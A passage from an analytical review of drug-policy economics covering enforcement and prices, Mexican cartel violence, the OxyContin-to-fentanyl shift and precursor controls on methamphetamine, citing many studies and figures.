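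Most of the price fall took place in the 1980s, and the best explanation is that the market grew, which spread police effort over far more cocaine. Dealers also became more efficient. Cocaine retailing moved from friends in nightclubs to full-time sellers on street corners, and smugglers shifted from Miami to the southwestern border. Because the same police pursue both drugs, the cocaine boom may have made heroin safer to sell as well. Caulkins and Reuter suggest falling demand and less violence as explanations for the slower price decline after 1990.

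Tougher enforcement may still have had an effect. Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated in 2004 that cocaine prices would have fallen further without it. Prices also tend to rise more steeply between wholesale and retail in the United States than in Britain, as one would expect where domestic enforcement is tougher.

Caulkins and Reuter think that modest enforcement achieves most of the price increase, so they suggest that the United States could halve its drug prisoner population of 500,000 without much effect on drug use. Their reading of the record is reasonable, but the effect on drug use is a forecast.

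### From the border to the street

Governments also try to raise prices by seizing drugs at the border or destroying crops abroad. The effect on users depends on how a price increase passes down the chain of dealers, which economists model in two ways.

Suppose a kilogram of heroin costs $50,000 when it enters the country at El Paso and $500,000 on the streets of Chicago, and that better border enforcement raises the import price to $75,000. In the additive model, heroin is a raw material for the dealers. Each dealer passes on the extra $25,000, plus a little for losses, so the street price rises by about 5%. In the multiplicative model, dealers' other costs rise with the value of the heroin they handle, because more valuable heroin is more tempting to steal. Every price in the chain rises by 50%, and a kilogram sells for $750,000 in Chicago.

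Cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the multiplicative model well. But prices were falling at every level, perhaps because the whole trade was becoming more efficient, so this fit does not show that falling import prices caused street prices to fall. Caulkins and Reuter leave the question open and mention a possible compromise, in which the additive model applies to wholesale trade and the multiplicative model to expensive retail sales.

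Crop eradication looks weak under the additive model. Source-country prices are only 1–2% of retail prices, so even a fivefold increase would add only 4 to 8% to them. Coca and opium prices have swung widely with little visible effect on street prices in Los Angeles or London. Farmers may not gain from a shortage either. In Fox News' *Mexican drug lord 'El Mencho' killed, Americans warned of escalating cartel violence*, an analyst named Wainwright explains that a single trafficking group is often the only local buyer of coca leaf. Farmers then have no rival buyer to bid up the price.

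Retail prices seem to depend mainly on conditions in the country where people use the drugs. Over time, American cocaine prices have followed American heroin prices more closely than they have followed European cocaine prices. This fits the cost breakdown, since most of the markup comes after import. But it makes the puzzle harder to explain, because the United States directed most of its tougher enforcement at domestic dealers.

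### Preventing a mass market and shrinking one

A drug market may have more than one stable size. It tends to stay small when few people use the drug, because buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, users face more disapproval, and police can concentrate on a handful of dealers. Once use is widespread, the market tends to stay large, because buyers know several sellers and losing one makes little difference. If the market grows past a tipping point between these two sizes, it keeps growing on its own.

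In most of the models that Caulkins and Reuter review, the tipping point is much closer to the small market than to the large one, so use may need to reach only a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level before growth sustains itself. Authorities therefore have little time to act and may not yet see the drug as a problem.

Arrests could also disrupt the drug trade more in a drug's early years. Street dealers are easy to replace at any time, but new smugglers and wholesalers usually learn the business from existing ones. When there are only a few of them and demand is growing faster than they can train others, arresting some can slow the drug's spread. Years later, the wholesalers who remain after an arrest can make up for the lost supply by ordering more.

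Few countries have pushed a mass drug market back to a low level. Communist China suppressed its opium market in the 1950s, using coercion that Caulkins and Reuter consider incompatible with even modest civil rights. They know of no democratic government that has done the same.

An established market can still suffer a severe shock, as Australia's did during its heroin shortage. The price of a pure gram tripled from $750 in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001, and was still $1,500 in 2003. Overdoses fell by as much as 80% within three months. Police had broken up a major smuggling operation in October 2000, though researchers disagree about whether this caused the shortage. Australia's borders are also easier to defend than those of the United States. The American cocaine shortage of 1989–1990 was milder. Prices were 50 to 100% higher at its peak, and it lasted about 18 months.

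Such shortages can save lives even if they don't last, and some young people may pass the age at which they would have started using the drug. But governments can't produce shortages on demand, and most past disruptions depended partly on luck.

The evidence that enforcement prevents widespread drug use is suggestive at best. Methamphetamine was popular on the West Coast by 1995 but became widely used in Missouri only later. Legal products usually spread across the country much faster, so enforcement may have delayed the drug's arrival by a decade or more. The supply of LSD dried up around 2001 after the authorities imprisoned a few key producers. Many other drugs with potential for abuse never developed a mass market.

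Enforcement may explain some of these cases, but a drug can also fail because people don't like it or because fashion changes. Caulkins and Reuter acknowledge that there is almost no good direct evidence either way. The case for early enforcement therefore rests mainly on theory and on the lack of success against large markets.

### How much users respond to price

Payne and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of how much users buy at different prices. They took the median estimate from each study for each drug and averaged the results. The mean elasticity was about −0.9 for all drugs together, −0.94 for heroin and −0.84 for cocaine.

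By their account, Gallet's earlier review gave an average much closer to zero, −0.33. About half of its studies measured participation, meaning whether people use a drug at all. A daily user may buy less when the price rises without quitting, so participation responds less to price than quantity does.

The average price elasticity for cocaine, −0.84, depends heavily on one study. It comes from nine studies with estimates from −0.10 to −2.44, and the −2.44 is from the only British study. Without that study, the mean is −0.64. The difference affects spending more than consumption. If the price doubles, spending rises by 12% at an elasticity of −0.84, but by 28% at −0.64.

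Saffer and Chaloupka (1995), in *The Demand for Illicit Drugs*, found a stronger response to price. They combined official price data with a household survey of 49,802 people and estimated price elasticities of −1.60 to −1.80 for heroin and −0.72 to −1.10 for cocaine. They predicted that legalisation would double heroin consumption and increase cocaine consumption by half.

Household surveys, however, miss many of the heaviest users, and estimates based on them tend to show a larger response to price than estimates for dependent users. That matters because hard-core users account for 84% of spending on cocaine and 93% on heroin. Demand in the whole market is probably inelastic, but perhaps only slightly.

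Users also respond more to a price rise if it lasts. One study of opium in Taiwan between 1895 and 1945 found an elasticity of −0.48 in the short run and −1.38 in the long run. A price rise caused by a sudden shortage can therefore increase dealers' revenue even when a permanent rise of the same size would reduce it.

### Colombian seizures and Mexican homicides

Traffickers' revenue can rise much more than users' spending. In the El Paso example, the street price of heroin rises by 5% under the additive model. At an elasticity of −0.9, users buy about 4% less, but importers receive 50% more for each kilogram, so importers' revenue rises by about 44%. Under the multiplicative model, it rises by only 4%. If the additive model is roughly right for wholesale trade, a shortage gives traffickers much more revenue to fight over.

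In *Scarcity without Leviathan*, Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020) tested whether cocaine shortages increased violence in Mexico. Mexican cartels buy most of their cocaine from Colombia and smuggle it into the United States. In 2006 Colombia shifted effort from eradicating crops to intercepting shipments and destroying laboratories. Its cocaine seizures rose from 127 tonnes in 2006 to 203 tonnes in 2009. Drug-related killings in Mexico rose from 2,760 in 2007 to 15,258 in 2010.

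Those trends alone prove little, because Mexico's president, Felipe Calderón, began his own campaign against the cartels in December 2006. Castillo and colleagues therefore used monthly data from then until December 2010. After allowing for long-term trends, they compared months in which Colombia happened to seize more cocaine with months in which it seized less. A seizure in Colombia should affect Mexican cartels only by making cocaine scarcer, whereas a seizure in Mexico could also weaken one cartel against its rivals.

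*Scarcity without Leviathan*, the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, reports that a 10% increase in Colombian seizures raised Mexico's homicide rate by about 0.6–0.9%. In the fifth of municipalities closest to the US border, the increase was 1.2–1.6%. Violence also rose more where at least two cartels operated, and where voters had traditionally supported Calderón's National Action Party (PAN). Fights over smuggling revenue would produce this pattern, which would be hard to explain as a coincidence of timing. But the method would fail if Colombian and Mexican forces tended to step up operations in the same months.

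Castillo and colleagues estimate that the fall in Colombian supply accounts for 10–14% of the rise in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2009. In a 2014 version of the paper, they had estimated that scarcity accounted for 21% of the rise in homicides in the north between 2006 and 2010, and 46% of the rise in drug-related ones.

These shares are less certain than the monthly result. Colombia's net supply fell by 320 tonnes, from 520 to 200, but its annual seizures rose by only 76 tonnes, so most of the fall must have come from lower production, perhaps partly because the government destroyed laboratories. American wholesale prices rose by 70%, from $40 to $68 a gram. If American purchases had fallen as steeply as Colombian supply, traffickers' revenue would have dropped by about a third. For revenue to rise, other sources must have replaced much of the lost supply, or other destinations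 must have taken much of the cut. The monthly estimates also measure the effect of temporary shortages, when users have had little time to cut back, so a lasting shortage might cause less violence.

### Crackdowns in Mexico

Even by the higher national estimate, other causes account for 86% of the increase in Mexican homicides. Calderón's campaign was probably one of them. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied its effects through close elections for mayor. PAN mayors were more likely to support the campaign, but towns that elected them by a wide margin may have differed from other towns in many ways. Very close results were nearly a matter of chance, so towns where a PAN candidate narrowly won should otherwise have been similar to towns where one narrowly lost.

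Drug-related violence rose substantially in the towns where the PAN narrowly won. Dell's evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the traffickers who controlled a town and that rivals then tried to take it over. This violence doesn't require a change in the price of cocaine, so a crackdown can lead to more killing even if demand is elastic and traffickers' total revenue falls.

*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* also uses a network model to predict where traffickers would redirect their shipments after a PAN victory. Violence increased along those alternative routes, so a study of only the towns with new PAN mayors would have missed some of the harm.

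Cooperation between municipalities might limit such displacement. Emilio Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) also used close Mexican elections, and found that a municipality cooperated more with its neighbours on law enforcement if the neighbours' governing party had narrowly won there than if it had narrowly lost. The effect was strongest during periods of widespread violence.

*The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) models how seizures and the removal of leaders affect violence. Traffickers can share a market peacefully if they expect to profit from the arrangement for a long time. Seizures can raise profits and make a rival's share more tempting. After a leader is killed, a successor who expects to die soon has less reason to keep a truce. In the model, targeting the most violent traffickers is the only way governments can reduce violence without increasing the drug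 supply.

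## From prescription opioids to heroin and fentanyl

When a drug becomes scarce or harder to use, some users switch to another, which can be deadlier. This happened in the United States after 2010. The maker of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, redesigned its pills to make them harder to crush, and some people who had been misusing them turned to heroin. A few years later, sellers began replacing heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong. There is good evidence that the redesigned pill caused much of the switch to heroin. Researchers still disagree about whether drug enforcement caused the switch to fentanyl.

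### The new OxyContin pill

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. Each pill contains a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, and releases it over 12 hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, so people who misused it often chewed, snorted or injected it. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original and replaced it with a pill that turned gummy when crushed. The price did not change, and patients who swallowed the pill whole got the same pain relief.

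This was a change to one product in a legal market, not a ban. Doctors could still prescribe the drug, and sellers didn't need extra pay for the risk of prison. But for people who wanted to crush the pills, the change had much the same effect as a sudden cut in supply. Only Purdue made OxyContin, so no other producer could supply the old version, and researchers could study how users responded without having to separate out the reactions of rival producers.

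### Heroin deaths after 2010

The new pill reached every state at once, so there was no unaffected state to compare with. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. Before the change, annual misuse rates ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Misuse then fell by nearly half in the states where it had been most common and rose slightly where it had been rarest. Nationally, it fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

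Heroin deaths moved the other way. Before 2010, they had almost no relation to a state's OxyContin misuse. By 2013, an extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. That is more than the gap in misuse between Illinois and Rhode Island, so a more realistic comparison is between states one standard deviation, or 0.23 points, apart. That difference was associated with about 0.6 more deaths per 100,000, compared with an average of about 1 before the change.

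Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The death rate doubled in those years, and they calculate that it would have risen by 21% without the new pill. The 21% is their estimate for a hypothetical state where nobody misused OxyContin. No such state existed, so their national estimate is less convincing than their comparison between states.

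Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, fitted a curve to each national series, tested a bend at every possible date between 2009 and 2011, and picked the date that fitted best. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids they checked turned downwards at the same time, which makes a general crackdown on painkillers an unlikely cause. The exact month deserves less weight, because pharmacies took time to sell their old stock, and the original pill still made up about 7% of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011.

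The main competing explanation is a crackdown in Florida, which received a quarter of the country's oxycodone shipments in 2009. Many went to "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and sold opioids on the spot, often to people from other states. The authorities closed many of these clinics around this time, though the most important measures came in the second half of 2011. Heroin deaths rose 4.5-fold by the end of 2014 in states whose residents had used the Florida clinics, and 3.5-fold in the others. Evans and colleagues therefore conclude that the crackdown can explain at most a quarter of the rise in the first group. When Alpert and colleagues left Florida out, their estimate became slightly larger.

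Neither team found that the new pill saved lives overall. Alpert and colleagues detected no change in total overdose deaths through 2013, but their estimate is imprecise. Evans and colleagues write that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. That claim is too strong, because failing to detect a change in the national trend of combined heroin and opioid deaths doesn't show that the two effects cancelled exactly.

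Their comparison of states is more informative. After 2010, combined deaths grew more slowly in states where oxycodone had been common but heroin scarce, while growth did not slow in states where both had been common. Restricting the pills seems to have helped least where people could most easily buy a more dangerous drug.

### How many people have to switch

A restriction can reduce the number of users and still increase deaths. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of people who use heroin. If 1,000 people stop misusing pills, 1.5 fewer of them die each year. But if 300 of them take up heroin, 1.5 of those die each year, which offsets the reduction. By these figures, the restriction saves lives only if fewer than 30% of those who give up pills move to heroin.

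In a survey of drug-treatment patients that both teams cite, about a third of OxyContin users had replaced it with another drug, and only 3% had stopped using drugs. Of those who switched, 70% chose heroin. So nearly two-thirds of the patients who gave up OxyContin went to heroin, about twice the 30% threshold. But people in treatment were probably heavier users than most and more likely to die from pills as well, so their threshold should be higher. A much smaller share of everyone who misused painkillers took up heroin.

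The new pill could still have saved lives later by preventing new addictions. Evans and colleagues estimated that this would avoid only about 120 deaths a year. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the same states to 2017 and found no sign of this benefit. In states where misuse had been higher, more people were entering treatment for heroin for the first time.

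By then these states also had more overdose deaths overall. Earlier misuse that was one standard deviation higher was associated with 4.7 more deaths per 100,000 people in 2017. Most of the increase involved synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl. Deaths involving cocaine also rose, but almost all of that rise was in deaths that also involved a synthetic opioid.

Powell and Pacula argue that the new pill pushed people into illegal markets, and that sellers then brought in fentanyl to meet the extra demand. This is plausible, but the link is weaker than for heroin because fentanyl deaths began to diverge only in 2013. Fentanyl also spread first in the eastern states, where heroin was usually a white powder, which mixes with fentanyl more easily than the black tar heroin common in the west. If the eastern states also had more OxyContin misuse, some of the apparent effect could be due to geography.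 But Powell and Pacula show that misuse differed widely even between neighbouring states, which makes a purely regional explanation less likely.

### Fentanyl's advantages for sellers

Police laboratories reported fewer than 1,000 samples containing fentanyl in 2013 and more than 59,000 in 2017, according to *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids* (2019), a study for the research organisation RAND by Pardo, Taylor, Caulkins, Reuter and colleagues. Synthetic opioids contributed to nearly 29,000 deaths in the United States in 2017, according to official figures cited in Reason's *How Innovative Responses to Prohibition Set Off a Deadly Fentanyl Explosion*.

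Heroin is made from a crop that farmers must grow and harvest, whereas chemists can make fentanyl entirely from chemicals. Fentanyl's greatest advantage is its strength, since one kilogram can replace about 50 kilograms of heroin. It is therefore cheaper per dose as long as it costs less than about 50 times as much per kilogram as heroin. In the earlier El Paso example, heroin cost $50,000 a kilogram at the border. At the same price per kilogram, fentanyl would cost a wholesaler about one-fiftieth as much per dose. The actual difference depends on what smugglers charge for each drug, but Pardo and colleagues also describe fentanyl as the cheaper of the two.

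Switching to fentanyl could save importers and wholesalers, who decided what went into the powder, almost their entire purchase cost. Users had much less to gain. In the same example, heroin sold for $500,000 a kilogram on the streets of Chicago, so the drug itself made up only a tenth of the street price. Even free fentanyl would have cut that price by little more than a tenth if other costs stayed the same.

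Fentanyl is also easy to send by post. A small parcel can hold enough for a local wholesaler, who can order it online from a foreign producer without dealing with a smuggling organisation.

Fentanyl's strength also makes mixing mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a dealer normally sells heroin at 50% purity. However badly he mixes it, no bag can contain more than twice the expected dose, because pure heroin is only twice as strong. To match that strength with fentanyl, he needs a powder that is 1% fentanyl and 99% filler. If a clump raises one bag to 5% fentanyl, that bag contains five times the expected dose, and neither he nor his customer can see the difference.

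Dealers may not know which drug they are selling, either. In 2017 Ohio had many deaths linked to carfentanil, which is far stronger than fentanyl. Fentanyl is especially dangerous when it gets into cocaine, because people who don't normally take opioids have no tolerance to them.

### The case for the iron law

Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis argue in *Today's fentanyl crisis* (2017) that the iron law of prohibition made this sequence predictable. They argue that restrictions on painkillers moved people to heroin, and action against heroin moved the market to fentanyl, just as Prohibition had favoured spirits over bulkier beer. They call the process iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment, and recommend reducing demand and making drug use less dangerous instead.

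A writer for the Cato Institute goes further and calls the iron law "almost the entire reason" that fentanyl has poisoned the American drug supply. Undark (2023), a science magazine, printed the opposite judgment, that the law is an "opinion with no empirical foundation".

The two steps in Beletsky and Davis's sequence have different causes. OxyContin users moved to heroin because it was cheap and available and the new pill no longer gave them what they wanted, not because heroin was easier to hide. Their move shows that restricting one drug can increase the use of a worse one, but it isn't evidence that smugglers prefer compact products. The switch from heroin to fentanyl is a better test of that preference, because sellers made the switch and fentanyl is much easier to smuggle.

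Legal cannabis is weaker evidence against the iron law than it looks. Caulkins and Humphreys (2023), writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, point out that cannabis became stronger after some states legalised it. Seized cannabis averaged no more than 5% THC, its main intoxicant, before 2000, but flower in licensed shops averaged over 20% within a few years of legalisation. So products can become stronger without a ban. But some of that increase may have happened while cannabis was still illegal, and smugglers could still have a reason to save space even if legal products also become stronger.

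### Cheap production, unwilling buyers and other countries

Fentanyl might have attracted sellers even under much lighter enforcement. In the worked example from the start, a unit of an illegal good costs $10 to make and $20 to conceal. Suppose an equally strong amount of fentanyl costs $1 to make and, because it takes up a fiftieth of the space, $0.40 to conceal. Switching then saves $9 on production and $19.60 on concealment. If lighter enforcement halves the cost of concealing both drugs, switching still saves $18.80. Even if sellers didn't need to conceal either drug, they would save $9.

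These numbers are invented, but they show why the two explanations are hard to separate. A ban makes fentanyl more attractive to a seller, yet relaxing enforcement might barely change the seller's decision. The numbers also show why the incentive to move to stronger drugs weakens. A drug 100 times as strong as fentanyl, roughly the Cato Institute's figure for carfentanil, could save at most another $0.40 on concealment. That may be too little to make up for the difficulty of measuring it out.

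The timing also suggests that cheaper production mattered. The United States had banned heroin for decades before fentanyl displaced it anywhere. There had been several outbreaks of illegal fentanyl since the late 1970s, but only a few chemists could make it, and the outbreaks were generally local and brief. Law enforcement ended one between 2005 and 2007. Pardo and colleagues attribute the much larger outbreak since 2013 to several changes in supply. Simpler production methods spread online, the Chinese chemical industry outgrew its regulators, and buyers could order from abroad with more privacy.

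*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, treats these changes as responses to prohibition. That seems right for anonymous ordering, which is most useful to people breaking the law. It is less convincing for cheap parcel delivery, which developed to serve legal trade, or for easier chemistry, which would lower costs under any law.

Most users didn't ask for fentanyl either. Many long-term heroin users dislike it because it wears off sooner and is more likely to kill them, although some come to prefer it. This is consistent with the seller's side of the iron law, but it is quite different from drinkers choosing whiskey because beer had become too expensive. The case is more like that of the Boston firm that put an industrial chemical in Jamaica ginger. Sellers could pass fentanyl off as heroin because nobody inspected or labelled the product. Illegality therefore helps explain why the switch was possible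 and why it killed so many people, even if stricter enforcement didn't cause the switch.

Similar laws have produced very different results elsewhere, so heroin's illegality alone can't explain fentanyl's spread. European countries also ban heroin, but by 2019 fentanyl had become a major problem in only a handful of them. It took over in Estonia about 20 years ago, partly because of a heroin shortage. Next door in Latvia, sellers went straight to chemical relatives of fentanyl, some of them stronger, without a lasting rise in drug deaths. In Sweden, dealers sold such drugs openly online as nasal sprays, and police disrupted much of the trade.

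The strictness of enforcement doesn't easily explain the pattern of overdose deaths. Pardo and colleagues found that deaths rose sharply in parts of the United States and Canada with widely different drug policies. Through 2017, the western United States had far fewer deaths than New England under the same federal laws. But part of that gap was a delay. San Francisco attributed nearly 60 overdoses to fentanyl in 2018, six times as many as in 2015. Pardo and colleagues knew of no market where a weaker opioid had replaced fentanyl once it became dominant, though American fentanyl deaths have fallen since 2023.

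On this evidence, cheaper and easier supply better explains why fentanyl arrived when it did. The ban gave sellers an extra reason to adopt it and removed the labels and inspections that might have protected users. The claim that tougher enforcement caused the switch remains unproven.

### What would settle the dispute

The long-run price of heroin is evidence against the idea that pressure on heroin dealers drove the switch to fentanyl. Such pressure should have made heroin scarcer or riskier to sell shortly before fentanyl appeared, but Evans and colleagues report that its price fell from more than $3,000 per pure gram in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012, adjusted for inflation. Researchers disagree about whether the price rose or fell after 2012. Pardo and colleagues doubt that a heroin shortage explains fentanyl's spread, because fentanyl reached Canada and parts of Europe without one.

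A stronger test would compare places where fentanyl was equally easy to buy but enforcement changed at different times. The changes would need a cause unrelated to overdoses, such as a budget cut or a court ruling, because police also respond to rising deaths. If fentanyl replaced heroin sooner where enforcement had become stricter, Beletsky and Davis's argument would be much better supported. If it replaced heroin at the same time everywhere, cheaper supply would look like the main cause.

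Researchers could also study the opposite case, in which a new producer or a simpler method makes fentanyl cheaper while enforcement stays the same. They could check whether fentanyl then spreads as quickly in lenient places as in strict ones.

Both tests need regular records of each drug's wholesale price, purity and seizures. Pardo and colleagues say the US government has failed badly at collecting data on drug markets and puts little effort into measuring even prices and quantities. Without those figures, nobody can work out how much of a seller's saving comes from cheaper production and how much from having a smaller quantity to hide.

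## Controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine and fentanyl

Jailing more drug dealers has done little to raise prices. Governments can also restrict precursors, the chemicals that producers turn into the finished drug. Officials then have fewer businesses to police, because only a handful of legal factories make some of these chemicals, just as only a handful of firms make advanced AI chips. In 1995 the US government cut off suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients and caused a severe shortage, but most of the shortage's effects had faded within 18 months. A shortage of fentanyl ingredients may explain why American overdose deaths began to fall in 2023. That fall has lasted longer, though researchers disagree about how much of it a shortage caused.

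### The 1995 methamphetamine shortage

Methamphetamine is a synthetic stimulant whose effects last much longer than cocaine's. Drug companies use its main ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, in cold medicines. Making these ingredients takes a large industrial plant. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by a Portland newspaper, reported only nine such factories worldwide. A few distributors supplied much of the illegal trade in the United States, so closing them could leave many laboratories short of ingredients at once.

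The government did this in mid-1995. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed, mainly with records from California.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
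| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%. These are very large effects for a drug policy. The price soon came back down, but this is a little misleading, because the drug stayed weaker than before for much longer.

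Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, which makes sense if demand is inelastic. If users halved their consumption when the price tripled, they spent about 50% more on drugs, so anyone who stole to pay for them still had a reason to steal. This calculation is rough because the price and the hospital figures recovered at different speeds.

The price data conflict. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) found no increase in 1995 in a series of methamphetamine prices. A broader quarterly series might not show a four-month spike in one state, but a tripling would be hard to miss. Other evidence supports a shortage. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996, and emergency-room visits involving the drug fell by 31% nationally while visits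 involving other drugs rose slightly.

The data can't show which government action caused the shortage, because a federal rule that extended controls to ephedrine tablets took effect in August 1995, within a few months of the closures.

### The rules of 1989, 1996 and 1997

James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu studied hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada after the 1995 rule and three other federal rules. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reports their results. Admissions fell by 35% in California after the 1989 rule, by 48–71% in the three states after the 1995 rule, and by 25–77% after the 1997 rule. They did not fall after the 1996 rule, probably because it covered products that large producers seldom used.

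Reuter and Caulkins accepted that such rules can work but doubted some of these figures. The 1989 rule came a few months after the US and Colombian governments began a major offensive against cocaine traffickers. Emergency-room visits involving heroin and marijuana also fell by about a third in that period, though the rule on methamphetamine ingredients could hardly have affected marijuana. Some or even most of the 35% fall may have had another cause. After the 1997 rule, the price rose by barely 10%, and only for one quarter. Of the five western cities where arrested people used the most methamphetamine, their use fell only in San Diego. The evidence is therefore strongest for the 1995 shortage of the three.

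They also objected that Cunningham and Liu measured the size of each initial drop instead of the total harm prevented. Suppose admissions fall by half and then climb steadily back to normal over 18 months. The average reduction is 25%, so the shortage prevents only four and a half months' worth of admissions. But the rule burdens pharmacies, manufacturers and patients for as long as it stays in force, which could be decades.

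### Why the market recovered

Producers could respond to a shortage by getting the same ingredient elsewhere or by switching to a different one. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) reports that each federal law left some sources unregulated and that producers moved to those sources each time. When bulk supplies became difficult to buy, many small laboratories turned to cold medicines sold in shops. Larger operations could import ingredients or move abroad.

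An alternative supply of an ingredient can restore a drug's market even when it is expensive, partly because the ingredient may be a small share of the street price. As an invented example, suppose an ingredient makes up 5% of the street price and producers lose their legal supplier. At first they can't make the drug, so the street price shoots up. Then a smuggler offers the same ingredient at ten times its old price. Producers pay it, and the street price settles 45% above where it started. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, users buy about 17% less than before the shortage. For any drug whose ingredients are cheap relative to its final price, the lasting effect will be much smaller than the first shock.

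A control on an ingredient therefore has to keep producers from getting useful quantities of it or of any substitute, not just raise its price.

### Pharmacy limits and the move to Mexico

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing the two ingredients. Most of these laws limited how much a customer could buy, moved the products behind the counter and required identification. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

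They estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and production capacity within a state by about a quarter. The price barely changed, with estimates ranging from a fall of $1.83 a gram to a rise of $2.89, against an average price of $49. If anything, purity rose. They found no significant change in drug arrests or in the share of positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients. They conclude that users found methamphetamine from out of state.

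That is probably right, but the drug tests are a weak check on it. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that domestic laboratories, excluding the largest, provided about 35% of the American methamphetamine supply in 2004. Losing a quarter of that share would reduce the supply by about 9%, which drug tests might not detect. A urine test also shows only whether somebody used the drug in the past few days, and it would usually still be positive if they had taken half as much.

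In a later study, Freylejer and Orr (2023) did find higher prices. According to Giommoni and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr estimated that the state laws more than doubled the cost of domestic production and raised prices by 30–35% near the Mexican border and by 40–55% in the areas farthest from it. They also estimated that Mexican methamphetamine offset between 62% and 83% of the price increase that would otherwise have occurred. The two studies' results on price differ, but both found that imports replaced much of what American laboratories had made.

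Stricter laws had similar results. Mississippi made the medicines prescription-only in 2010, and Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (a different Cunningham) found fewer small laboratories but no effect on methamphetamine prices.

By then production had moved. The number of large laboratories in the United States fell by 92% between 2001 and 2007, while seizures along the Mexican border rose sharply, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US law spur Mexico's meth sales?*. The pharmacy limits can't have caused all of this, since the number of laboratories began to fall before most of the limits existed. Closing small American laboratories still had benefits, because they leave toxic waste and sometimes catch fire.

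The Czech Republic, where most producers worked on a small scale, had a similar experience after it tightened its rules in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found that arrests and poisonings did not fall but organised crime, which could bring ingredients in from neighbouring countries, played a growing role. Such controls can favour large criminal groups because amateurs who depend on the local pharmacy have no other supplier.

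Authorities worldwide seized three times as much methamphetamine in 2024 as in 2014, according to *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, by the United Nations drugs office (UNODC). Over the same decade, seizures of methamphetamine ingredients fell by 85% and the number of laboratories police dismantled fell by 94%. UNODC attributes the declines to production growing in scale and moving to countries with weaker controls, though part of the fall in dismantled laboratories reflects a narrower definition of a laboratory.

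### How long other shortages lasted

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on drug ingredients and judged 14 of the controls effective. These were both closures of suppliers, 5 of the 10 controls on wholesale trade, and 7 of the 25 controls on retail sales. They judged some of the retail controls effective because the number of small laboratories fell, although there was no sign that people used less of the drug. They also counted the 1995 closures and the August 1995 rule as separate successes, although the two may have caused a single shortage.

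Some of the effects in the review lasted for years.

| Control | Drug | Reported effect | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US wholesale rule, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2–5 years |
| US wholesale rule, 1989 | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1–2 years |
| US rule on a substitute processing chemical, 2006 | Cocaine | Price up 100%, past-year use down 32% | At least 7 years |
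| Closure of a Mexican chemical company, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Past-year use in the United States down 35% | About 7 years, with a partial recovery |

All of these figures come from Cunningham's team, and other events could explain much of them. The 1989 rule coincided with the offensive against cocaine. The 2006 rule took effect in December of that year, just as Mexico began its campaign against the cartels and shortly before Colombia's cocaine supply shrank. The doubling of the American cocaine price would be unsurprising in those circumstances even without the rule. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, argues that the team, across its twelve studies, often assumes that a rule takes effect on a particular date and pays too little attention to other causes of a sudden change.

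The methamphetamine market recovered quickly in 1995, but the Mexican closure seems to have had a longer effect. Mexico had already limited imports of pseudoephedrine in 2005. In March 2007 it acted against a company that it accused of importing the chemical illegally, and in 2008 it banned almost all uses of it. The number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by about half a million, and R&D World reports that it generally stayed below its earlier level until the study ended in 2014. Mexico's campaign against the cartels may have contributed. The timing of the closure, between two other restrictions, may also have mattered because it left producers with fewer alternative sources. The 2008 ban had little measurable effect by itself, but it may have helped prolong the shortage.

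Giommoni and colleagues estimate that methamphetamine shortages usually last between four months and two years, though some of the effects in their own review lasted longer. They expect heroin and cocaine shortages to last longer than methamphetamine shortages, because heroin and cocaine producers can't relocate as easily and have fewer substitutes for the chemicals they use than methamphetamine producers. By that reasoning, a shortage of fentanyl, which is also fully synthetic, should end quickly.

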